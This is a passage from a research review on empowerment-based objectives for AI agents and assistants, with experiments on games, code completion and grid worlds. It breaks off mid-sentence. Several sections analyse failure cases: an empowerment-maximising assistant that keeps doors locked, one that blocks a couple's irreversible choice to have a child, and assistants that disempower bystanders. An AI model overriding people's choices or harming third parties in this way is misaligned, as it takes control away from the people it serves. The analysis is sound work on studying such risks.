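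An experiment then compared players who could recognise the elements with players who could not. Ninety-seven people played *Tiny Alchemy*, a simplified version with 345 elements to discover. Another 98 played *Tiny Pixels*, which had the same hidden rules but scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in *Tiny Alchemy* but −0.05 in *Tiny Pixels*, so the preference had gone. People can favour versatile things only if they can recognise them, and here they relied on what they already knew about the world.

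Empowerment predicted players' choices in this study, which is stronger evidence than a correlation with success. It is harder to say whether players wanted empowerment for its own sake. A player who wants to collect as many elements as possible should make humans before aliens, just as a hedging agent goes to B. In the two experimental versions, participants earned money for each new element, so making versatile ones was a sensible way to earn more. Players also keep every element they make. Choosing a versatile one uses a turn but closes off no options, so the game cannot measure what players would give up for more options. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that other strategies, such as setting out to make a solar cell, could also explain the behaviour.

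### What successful explorers have in common

Lidayan and colleagues had people play Crafter, a Minecraft-like game, and told them how the controller worked but not what to aim for. Their analysis covers 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, who could play for up to 20 minutes. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300. The researchers scored exploration mainly by players' achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, which the game did not display.

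Among both adults and children, players with more achievements also had higher empowerment and entropy (the variety of states a player visited). The 2025 version of the paper found no significant link between information gain and human exploration scores, but the version published in November 2026 found one for adults, though not for children's overall scores.

This study links empowerment with success but does not test whether empowerment predicts players' choices. The researchers estimated each player's one-step empowerment in every state from the results of that player's own actions, and treated untried actions as having random results. The total over all states therefore grows with experience, even if the player has no preference for high-empowerment states. The total also overlaps with the achievements, since a state included the player's inventory and many achievements add something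 to the inventory.

The software agents show that an agent can reach high total empowerment without a motive for control. One kind, NovelD, received rewards for moving from familiar into unfamiliar situations. None of the agents received a reward for empowerment, because it took too much computation to calculate, but the NovelD agents still ended with more of it than the children did. Lidayan and colleagues write that human performance "appeared to be driven by empowerment", but these correlations can't support that claim.

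Another possible explanation is that people gain control over a game because they keep setting themselves particular goals, in which case empowerment would be a by-product. In recordings of the children talking to themselves, some named goals, such as "I need to mine some stuff". Among the ten children who spoke enough for the analysis, those who named goals more often reached more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.80. However, ten children is a very small sample, and eager players may simply talk more about their plans.

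### Looking for the effect of training

None of these studies changed how an agent was trained and then measured whether it preferred versatile states. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this by varying the number of training tasks or announcing them later, although several come close.

The nearest is *No Reset*, whose training method, Seq-RL, gives an agent credit for the tasks that come after the present one. A language model works through six tasks in a row, starting from a long record of earlier work. Its reward for each task is

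0.85 × (its score on that task) + 0.15 × (its average score on the later ones).

The second term rewards the model for leaving things in a useful state. The controls remove one ingredient at a time. The table shows the percentage of programming tasks the model solved in long sessions without resets, after training that included no programming.

| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 25.6 |
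| Separate tasks | 24.4 |
| Separate tasks after a long record | 41.3 |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier record | 36.9 |
| Six tasks in a row after a long record (Seq-RL) | 42.0 |

Most of the improvement came from practice with long records. A further control, which gave the model no credit for later tasks, showed that this credit added only a small gain on the digital-assistant tasks. Seq-RL also raised the share of single search tasks in which the model wrote programs from 34 to 80 per cent. No later task followed these, so the programs could not have been preparation for one. But a program also helps with the task at hand, and the researchers did not report this behaviour for the model trained without credit for later tasks. The experiment measured accuracy, effort and working habits, and did not offer the model a choice between a versatile position and one that took less effort.

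*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) is about the variety of training tasks, but its agents can see which item they have to obtain, so they never have to act without knowing the task. Robots that prepare a home for later jobs do have to act before they know the task. But in *Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (2024) and *Courteous Anticipation*, the designers made preparation part of the objective, as Dhakal and colleagues did in their planner.

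The missing experiment would train otherwise identical agents on one, four, 16 or more tasks until all of them were equally good at the tasks they had practised. During training, half of each group would learn which task they face before choosing a position, and half afterwards. The experiment would then put the agents in unfamiliar worlds and measure how much reward they give up to reach a more versatile position, both before they know the task and after a final announcement. Comparing the groups would show whether training on more tasks or announcing the task later creates the preference for versatile positions.

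## Helping people by raising their empowerment

An assistant often has the same problem as an agent waiting for its task, except that the unknown goal is someone else's. For example, a robot that controls a row of closed doors may not know which room an approaching person wants. It can guess the room and open that door, or it can open whichever doors give the person the most choice and leave the decision to them. The second approach makes the person's empowerment the robot's objective.

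Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the idea of helping people by raising their empowerment to 2017, when Salge and Polani proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics with three rules based on empowerment. One of these rules has the robot keep the human's empowerment high. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) believe they were the first to use the idea successfully with real people. Their paper, *AvE* ("Assistance via Empowerment"), uses an example with four doors to show that raising a person's empowerment is different from opening every door. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening B and C gives the person as much empowerment as opening all four.

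An empowering assistant also leaves the rest of the task to the person. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, an empowering robot moves them and lets the person walk through instead of carrying the person to the far end.

### Guessing the goal or widening the choice

The usual approach is goal inference. The assistant starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. Whenever the person acts, it multiplies each goal's probability by the chance that someone with that goal would have acted that way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a person is equally likely to be heading for the left or the right room, and steps left 90 per cent of the time when heading for the left room and 20 per cent when heading for the right. After one step to the left, the probability that the person is heading for the left room is 0.45/0.55, or about 82 per cent.

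Inferring a person's goal from a list of candidates works if the true goal is on the list and the person behaves roughly as the assistant expects. It can fail if there are too many candidates to tell apart or if the person makes mistakes that the assistant's model of them doesn't allow for.

Whether the assistant should guess what the person wants or raise their empowerment depends partly on how likely the guess is to be right. Suppose the panel of coloured buttons at position B has broken. The assistant can make the colour it thinks the person wants, or it can repair the panel so that the person can make any colour. The right colour is worth 1, and the delay for the repair subtracts 0.2. Guessing has an expected value of q, the probability that the guess is right, and repairing has a value of 0.8, so the assistant should guess only if q is above 0.8. The repair is worth more if the person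 will want more colours later, because the panel will still be working. If the person can't press buttons, the repair is worth nothing, no matter how many bits it adds to their calculated empowerment.

### Boxes that trap a person

Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid where a simulated person walks straight towards a goal but cannot move the heavy blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block to any free neighbouring cell. It sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. To estimate the person's empowerment, it simulates 1,000 short futures and takes the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and blocks.

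Each trial began with the person boxed in, either in a corner or at the centre. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, then the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person in a corner | Person at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%; 4.1 | 100%; 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%; 4.35 | 100%; 2.57 |
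| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%; 4.51 | 55%; 3.3 |
| Infers the goal with every cell as a candidate | 90%; 4.35 | 50%; 2.27 |
| Raises estimated empowerment | 100%; 5.24 | 100%; 4.8 |

Goal inference was as reliable as empowerment and took fewer steps when its list was short and correct, but it failed in about half the trials at the centre when the list was long or wrong. The step counts in those rows are misleadingly low because they leave out the failures.

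Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither ever made progress. An empowering assistant would move the block, because a block beside a person leaves them fewer places to go.

Other forms of goal inference might have avoided these failures. An assistant that avoided putting possible goals out of reach, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend, might not have covered the goal, or might have uncovered it again. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment when inference gets stuck. The grid also suited empowerment, because the goal could be anywhere in it and the person needed freedom of movement.

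Goal inference has also improved since 2020. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) presents a new method that infers a person's goals while they steer a robot. In its user study, 11 of 12 participants preferred this method, and the other preferred steering without help. Participants complained that a rival method "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". Wrong guesses are still a problem, but a better inference method can satisfy most users.

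### Spread as a stand-in for capacity

Counting final arrangements works on a grid but not in a continuous world, where almost every simulated future ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues needed a substitute that a computer could calculate while a person was playing. They simulate several random sequences of actions from the present state and take the variance of the final states, which measures how widely those states are spread.

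For a swinging pendulum, both this spread and empowerment are highest in the upright position. But the two measures can rank situations differently. If someone can reliably reach two points ten metres apart, the variance is 25 square metres and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach ten points spaced one metre apart, the variance falls to 8.25 square metres but the empowerment rises to 3.32 bits. Random noise also increases the spread without giving the person any control, so Du and colleagues assume that noise is low and about the same everywhere.

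In the grid, an assistant that used the spread succeeded in 99 per cent of the corner trials and all of the central ones, but the person needed an average of 8.79 steps in the corner trials and 6.71 in the central ones. The assistant occasionally covered the goal with a block, as had also happened with goal inference.

Many tiny differences between outcomes can inflate channel capacity, but they add little to variance because variance depends on distance. Variance may therefore be the better guide for everyday physical tasks. This difference also means that when AvE's proxy succeeds, the result is evidence that giving people room to move helps them, and only indirect evidence for maximising the capacity defined by Klyubin and colleagues.

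### A copilot for a lunar lander

The study with real people used *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A software copilot shared the controls and could replace the player's action when it rated that action much worse than the best one available. The copilot had no information about where the flags were, but it had a record of the player's last 20 inputs.

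Du and colleagues trained two copilots, one with a bonus for the spread of the lander's possible positions and one without it. Both also received a reward for landing at the flags, so both could learn to infer the goal from the player's inputs. The experiment therefore tests whether adding empowerment to a task reward helps, not whether empowerment can replace that reward.

With simulated pilots, the bonus helped most when the pilot made random errors. A pilot that took a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of games when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 per cent with the empowering one. The bonus made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, which landed successfully in 38.4 per cent of games without it and 37.3 per cent with it.

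Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowering one. They also agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. They gave it higher ratings for control over the lander, but that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

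Players' comments suggest that the empowering copilot slowed and steadied the craft but left them less control over the left and right thrusters. They were still more successful in getting where they wanted to go, which is compatible with empowerment because it measures influence over outcomes rather than individual actions. A copilot with a simple bonus for flying slowly and upright might have done just as well, but the study did not include one. When the empowerment bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

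### Learning from what the person does

Myers and colleagues' method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates effective empowerment, which is how much information a person's actual actions carry about the future. Random simulations instead show what could happen if the person acted without any purpose.

Suppose a person goes to the left room on half of all visits and to the right room on the other half. If both doors are open, the person's first step gives 1 bit of information about which room they will end up in. If a box blocks the right-hand door, every visit ends in the left room and the first step gives no information. An assistant that maximises effective empowerment will therefore move the box without knowing where the person is going today.

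If nobody ever wants the right-hand room, moving the box raises potential empowerment but not effective empowerment. Effective empowerment therefore suits an assistant that should concentrate on options people use. However, it may give the assistant no credit for unblocking a door that never opened, because someone who has given up on the door will not try it again straight away.

ESR estimates this information through contrastive learning, subtracting one trained score from another as Song and colleagues' EELMA does. In ESR, the first score depends on both the person's action and the assistant's, and the second only on the assistant's, so the difference reflects what the person's action adds. This difference is the assistant's reward, so the assistant learns to create situations in which the person's choice matters.

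The person and the assistant act together, the scores are updated from their recorded experience, and the assistant then adjusts its policy. In the grid, an assistant that considered only the immediate reward did much worse than one that also counted later empowerment, with a discount factor of 0.9. The assistant doesn't need to be told how the world works or what the person wants, but it must see the person's actions.

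Myers and colleagues illustrate the measure as the size of the set of futures open to the person, like the radius in Ji and colleagues' theorem. This is exact only if the person chooses actions with the probabilities that achieve the channel's capacity. Otherwise, ESR's objective can be far below that capacity, and the experiments did not compare the two.

### A bound on the person's reward

Myers and colleagues also prove a connection between effective empowerment and how well the person does. Their Theorem 3.1 makes four assumptions:

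- The person's possible reward functions are spread uniformly, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable.
- Under some pair of policies for the person and the assistant, the person can reach every state with a probability above zero.
- The horizon is long enough, meaning that γ is close enough to 1.
- The person is Boltzmann-rational, which means choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected return).

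The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random. At β = 5, an action worth 0.2 more than another is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. Under these assumptions,

√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where E is the discounted total of effective empowerment, in nats, and J is the person's expected return averaged over the possible reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

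The proof starts from the inequality that Song and colleagues adapted: over a very long horizon, a person's actions carry no more information about the future than about the person's goal. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal the goal only if some actions are worth more than others, so the value at stake limits the information about the goal to at most (βJ/e)². Taking square roots gives the theorem.

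Rearranging the theorem gives J ≥ (e/β)√E. If E is 1 nat, the person's average return is at least 0.27 when β is 10, but the bound falls to 0.027 when β is 100. The bound is weaker for more rational people because they respond even to tiny differences in value, so their actions can reveal a goal that hardly matters.

This guarantee has the same limits as Ji and colleagues' theorem. An assistant could raise E while the person's actual reward fell, and the proof assumes that every state is equally likely to matter.

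### A partner in the kitchen

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR in the grid from *AvE*. With two blocks, ESR eventually did as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The random simulations behind AvE's proxy seem to become unreliable as the number of possible futures grows.

The harder test was *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve dishes. A simulated human, trained to imitate recorded play, cooked while the assistant moved ingredients and plates. The table gives average scores in three kitchens.

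| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR had the highest score in every kitchen, and it beat an assistant that presses buttons at random by 21, 40 and 32 per cent. Its lead over reward inference is less informative. An assistant that understood what the cook wanted should not do worse than random, but reward inference was hardly better than random in one kitchen, about equal in another and much worse in the third.

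In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the cook had put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that filling the cook's pot gives the cook's action more effect. An assistant trained to serve as many dishes as possible might have filled the other pot. The behaviour is good evidence that ESR follows the person's lead, and the scores suggest that following was useful here, but the partners were all simulated.

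### Writing the predictable part of a program

A programmer's text editor can suggest the next piece of code, which the programmer can accept with one key. Long suggestions often start well and then go wrong, for example by assuming the programmer wants a different function. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant called Empower to stop after writing the obvious part.

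The training data consists of finished programs. For each one, the method works as follows:

1. Cut the program at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the real continuation is, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or a bracket.
3. Multiply the probabilities together and keep the longest continuation for which −log₂ of the product stays below a threshold η.
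4. Train the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.98 and 0.3. With η = 0.32, their product must stay above 2⁻⁰·³², or about 0.8. It is 0.84 after three tokens and 0.25 after four, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The method needs no user ratings or list of goals. A language model, Gemma-3-27B, rather than people, wrote the programs in the training set. They were its attempts at 4,138 programming problems, including failed ones.

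### From uncertainty to empowerment

Ellis and colleagues connect this rule to effective empowerment by considering only the next token. The information it carries about the future text is

I(next token; future text) = H(next token) − H(next token | future text) ≤ H(next token).

If the next token is easy to predict, its entropy is low and writing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant may as well write it. This half of the argument is sound if the assistant can predict well what the programmer would type.

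The other half is weaker, because a token that is hard to predict need not have important consequences. A program works the same way whether a variable is called "total", "result" or "answer". If the future text includes the token itself, the token's effective empowerment equals its entropy, so the rule can give as much weight to choosing a name as to choosing an algorithm.

Two approximations move the rule further from empowerment. It uses the improbability of the token that came next instead of the average over all tokens that could have come next. It also adds up improbability across tokens, so a long run of easy tokens can reach the threshold. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the assistant stops after 4 tokens with η = 0.32 and after 54 with η = 4, although no token is harder than the rest. Ellis and colleagues used 0.32 with simulated programmers and 4 with real ones. They call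 their estimate "a rough approximation of the entropy", and it approximates empowerment even less closely.

### Simulated programmers

The main comparison used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. A language model simulated the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected a suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

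| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens | Trained on the next 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 17.0 | 15.6 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 18.3 | 19.8 | 15.2 |
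| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 16.5 |

Empower did best in all six combinations, though its lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is too small to be conclusive. The abstract gives an average improvement of 192 per cent over a trained baseline. In the detailed results, the average improvement over assistants trained on the next 20 tokens is about 107 per cent, and only one combination comes close to 192.

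The last two columns suggest that where the assistant stops matters to the gain. Short suggestions alone are not enough, because a ten-token limit seldom helped. Training on the same programs is not enough either, because assistants trained on a fixed length did much worse than Empower. Ellis and colleagues also tried training on random lengths with the Llama programmer, and that did not help.

The set-up may exaggerate the size of the effect. The simulated programmer could not change code once it was in the program, so accepting a bad suggestion did permanent damage, whereas a real programmer can delete bad code.

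### Eighteen real programmers

In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player walking across a grid with lava. They spent 25 minutes on it alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same language model without the Empower training, limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which. Ellis and colleagues chose these two assistants because people in a pilot study liked them best.

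| | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| People who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 31 per cent higher acceptance rate. Fourteen people preferred it and 4 did not. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. The difference in relevance was not significant.

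People clearly liked Empower, the quieter assistant, but it is less clear that it helped them more. The figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant. If those suggestions were of average length, people kept about 570 characters each from Empower and 1,430 from the other assistant. They also deleted about 22 per cent of the text they had accepted from Empower, compared with 16 per cent for the other assistant. People may have accepted mainly short suggestions, which would change these estimates. The published results do not include how many tests people passed or how quickly they finished, which would be better measures of help.

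The two assistants also differed in training, output length and where they stopped, so this study alone can't show which difference explains people's preference. The simulations separate these factors better, but they use artificial programmers.

### Other reasons to stop

A developer could arrive at much the same behaviour without considering empowerment. In *From Guessing to Placeholding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the effort programmers spend editing suggested code. In 3 million real interactions with a code assistant, they found that programmers had edited or rejected 61 per cent of suggestions. The rejected suggestions were still more than 80 per cent similar to what the programmers went on to write, so much of the trouble came from a few wrong details.

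Their assistant leaves a marked gap at an uncertain point and carries on after it. Suppose correcting a wrong guess takes ten seconds and filling a gap takes four. If the assistant's best guess has probability p, guessing takes 10(1 − p) seconds on average, so a gap is better whenever p is below 0.6. In general, the assistant should leave a gap when

p < 1 − (effort of filling a gap / effort of correcting an error).

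Zhu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on this principle and reduced expected editing effort by 19 to 50 per cent. Like Empower, their models leave uncertain details to the programmer, but the aim is to save the programmer from having to fix errors.

In 2025 the code editor company Cursor reported that a new suggestion model trained on users' responses made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. These changes resemble those in the Empower study, although the products and comparisons differ. Acceptance rate is an imperfect measure of help. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that focusing on it could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company now also measures how much accepted text programmers keep.

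The results for Empower are therefore good evidence that stopping at uncertain points helps, but weak evidence that empowerment is the reason. An experiment could test the reason by comparing important uncertain choices with unimportant ones. An assistant designed to preserve the programmer's influence over what the program does would stop before choosing an algorithm but would pick a variable name itself. Empower's rule treats both choices alike if they are equally unpredictable, and the editing rule depends only on confidence and the effort of a correction. If programmers did better with an assistant that stopped only at the important choices, that would support empowerment specifically.

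### Counting goals instead of bits

Another design from 2026 keeps the aim of helping without goal inference but gives up channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that bits of influence have no clear interpretation as an ability to attain goals. Their assistant has a list of goals that people might have and a model of how a person would pursue each one. It never estimates which goal the person actually has. For each goal g, it calculates C(g), the probability that the person would attain g if they tried, with a discount for delay. It then combines these into the person's individual power:

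individual power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals.

The exponent ζ sets how much weight the measure gives to reliable success, and Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. With the four colours as goals and no discount, individual power is 1 bit at position A, 2 bits at B and log₂ (4 × 0.7²), or 0.97 bits, at C. Empowerment places C much further below A, at 0.64 bits. With ζ = 1, individual power at C rises to 1.49 bits, which places C above A, as average reward does.

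A panel with a hundred unlabelled switches has a high capacity, but someone who cannot work out what the switches do will attain few goals with it. Unlike potential empowerment, individual power accounts for this because it models the person. But the designer must then supply the list of goals and a believable account of how people pursue them, which AvE, ESR and Empower do not require.

Heitzig and Potham's objective combines the power of everyone affected, with extra weight on those who have least. AvE, ESR and Empower each serve one person and can leave others with less control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this problem. Heitzig and Potham argue that an assistant with their objective would tend to communicate clearly, follow orders and avoid irreversible changes. So far they support this with proofs and simple worked cases, and they leave experiments to a companion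 paper.

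## How empowering assistants can fail

An assistant can give a person a great deal of empowerment and still leave them unable to get anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example. They link empowerment to success through goal revelation, the mutual information between the goal a person pursues and the resulting trajectory. Goal revelation measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happened.

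Suppose a person has N equally likely goals, none of them satisfied at the start, and no trajectory can satisfy two of them. Then

floor set by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ effective empowerment ≤ potential empowerment.

To see where the floor comes from, imagine an observer who always guesses the goal that the trajectory satisfies. The guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, so frequent success means that the trajectory reveals a lot about the goal. A result called Fano's inequality converts the success rate into bits. If the person succeeds with probability c, averaged over the goals, and c is at least 1/N, the floor is

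log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of an event with probability c. Goal revelation cannot exceed effective empowerment, because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The last inequality follows from the definitions of the two kinds of empowerment. At position C, where a person who wants one of the four colours gets it seven times in ten, all four quantities are 0.64 bits.

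Success therefore guarantees some empowerment, but empowerment does not guarantee any success.

### Seven switches and four locked doors

In the example, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to be in one particular room. A board beside them has seven switches that do nothing useful. The person has three steps, and at each step can try a door, flip a switch or wait. The assistant can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

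| What works | Distinguishable histories | Potential empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals the person can attain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Doors | 13 | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | All four |

With the switches on, the person can flip one of the seven switches or change nothing at each step. These eight distinguishable options make 512 histories over three steps. With the doors on, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hub throughout, which makes 13 histories. An assistant that maximises potential empowerment will turn on the switches and keep every door locked. Adding switches or steps strengthens this preference without limit.

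Counting only the final state, as the original definition of empowerment does, leads to the same choice. In three steps the person can put the board into 64 patterns (6 bits) but can end up in only five places (2.3 bits).

Effective empowerment handles this case better. Someone who keeps trying the locked doors has no effect while the switches are on, so their effective empowerment is zero. It rises to 2 bits when the doors are on instead. An assistant like ESR, which learns from what the person does, should therefore unlock the doors. But effective empowerment also includes aimless behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split it into goal revelation and influence that the person's goal does not explain. A bored person who flips switches at random can have 9 bits of effective empowerment, while someone who walks straight into the right room every time has 2. An assistant could therefore raise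 its score by giving people things to play with aimlessly.

### Buttons wired to the wrong colours

Goal revelation would rule out the switchboard, since nobody's goal involves it, but it would also be a poor objective. Suppose a person wants either red or blue and has a button for each. Each button works nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. An observer learns the person's goal from the colour when the button works and learns nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

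Now suppose someone swaps the wires. A person who wants red presses the red button and gets blue nine times in ten. The success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can still tell what the person wanted. Empowerment doesn't change either, because channel capacity doesn't depend on the labels on the buttons.

Most people would soon notice the swap and press the other button. The proof assumes that their behaviour stays fixed, so its result is most worrying for actions that people take rarely or whose results they see much later. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention an earlier remedy by Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who also rewarded the interface when users' commands depended consistently on the situation. This works if a confusing interface makes people's commands more erratic. Checking whether people achieve their goals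 avoids that assumption but requires knowing those goals.

These examples are deliberately extreme. To test less contrived worlds, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in their 1,000 groups of 50 random situations. The situation with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of groups. Picking a situation at random would match only 2 per cent of the time, though they describe their result as close to a coin flip. The disagreements were also usually small. On average, the situation with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

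So empowerment was a fairly good guide to goal revelation in these simulations. But every outcome was a possible goal and no button was mislabeled, so neither of the two failures could occur. The agreement also weakened as the number of actions and outcomes grew. An assistant in a house or an office would face far more outcomes, and most of them would be like the switches.

### Choices that close off other choices

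People sometimes want fewer options, even good ones. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has much less choice about where to go on holiday. They write that "we do not want assistive agents to stymie families from having children", and they regard this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment.

ESR adds up a person's effective empowerment over time, so the size of the conflict depends on how far ahead the assistant looks. Suppose a couple is equally likely to decide for or against having a child, so the decision carries 1 bit, and their later choices carry 3 bits per step without a child and 2 bits with one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later steps have a total weight of 9. Letting the couple decide gives 1 + 9 × 2.5 = 23.5 bits on average, and preventing them from having a child gives 0 + 9 × 3 = 27 bits.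 The assistant scores higher by interfering whenever the discount factor is above two thirds, because the decision adds its 1 bit only once, while having a child reduces the couple's options at every later step.

The calculation could easily give the opposite result. Parents have great influence over a child's life, and an assistant that counted this might conclude that having a child raises their empowerment. But then the couple's freedom would depend on which outcomes the designer had chosen to count. The same conflict arises when someone makes a promise, takes a vow, or wants to remove a temptation, like the dieter who would rather the restaurant had no cake.

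The best reply is that being able to commit is itself a kind of power. A person who can never permanently give up an option cannot have a child, keep a promise or finish a book. If the measure includes these as goals, an assistant that blocks them reduces the person's power. Heitzig and Potham use this reasoning to argue that an assistant maximising their measure, individual power, would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible action but would eventually obey.

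In one worked example, a person tells a robot to do either A or B. The person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96. A second confirmation would lose slightly more through delay than it gained by catching mistakes, so the robot asks once. It does not keep asking, because a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain either goal.

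However, the proof avoids much of the difficulty by assuming that the robot has committed in advance to obeying confirmed orders and considers only the person's power at the present moment. A robot that also takes into account the person's power next year must make the same calculation as the couple's assistant. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the robot asks for confirmation more often as it becomes more patient. The assistant's score would be safer if it excluded any loss of options that the person has knowingly chosen, but neither ESR nor individual power makes this exception.

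### People the assistant does not serve

A manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms makes it harder for everyone else to arrange a meeting. It need not intend any harm, because other people's plans are simply not part of its objective. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* calls the person the assistant serves the user and anyone else it affects a bystander. The paper defines the harm by comparing two assistants in the same world:

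bystander disempowerment = bystander's total effective empowerment with a reference assistant − the same total with the trained assistant.

Each total is the sum of the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting for less. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

A theorem gives conditions under which the bystander must lose. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant, it raises the user's total and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions, added up over the states it visits, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from everything else it does differently. The bystander is worse off overall if

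ηδ > ε.

For example, if the assistant takes three extra trade-off actions that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, and its other behaviour restores at most 1 bit, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. This simple accounting cannot predict how often an assistant will choose such trade-offs. It does show that a layout with opportunities for harm is not enough to cause harm, which also depends on the assistant's choices.

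Disempower-Grid is a set of small grid worlds, with walls and movable boxes, built to measure how often an assistant reduces a bystander's empowerment while assisting a user. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, which reappears elsewhere once they reach it. The assistant learns either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with the goal it infers the user has. The table gives the percentage of 100 random layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

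| What the assistant can do | Raises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In all four conditions, the empowering assistant harmed bystanders in fewer layouts than the goal-inferring one. The differences were clear for the two assistants without bodies but too small to be conclusive for the two with bodies. Helping someone with a known goal is therefore no safer for others, and in this test it was often worse. Giving the assistant more abilities did not steadily increase the harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

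These percentages include any loss to a bystander, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would have a rate of about 50 per cent. Only the 96 per cent figure is far above that, and the rates for empowering assistants without bodies are well below it. The results therefore show that harm to bystanders is common, but not that assistants generally do more harm than random behaviour would.

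The empowerment estimates are also rough. For each possible first move, the program lets everyone act at random for two more steps and records where the person ends up. This measures how much the person's next move matters when everyone acts at random afterwards, whereas the formal definition uses people's actual behaviour.

Recordings of the layouts with the most harm show how bystanders lost out:

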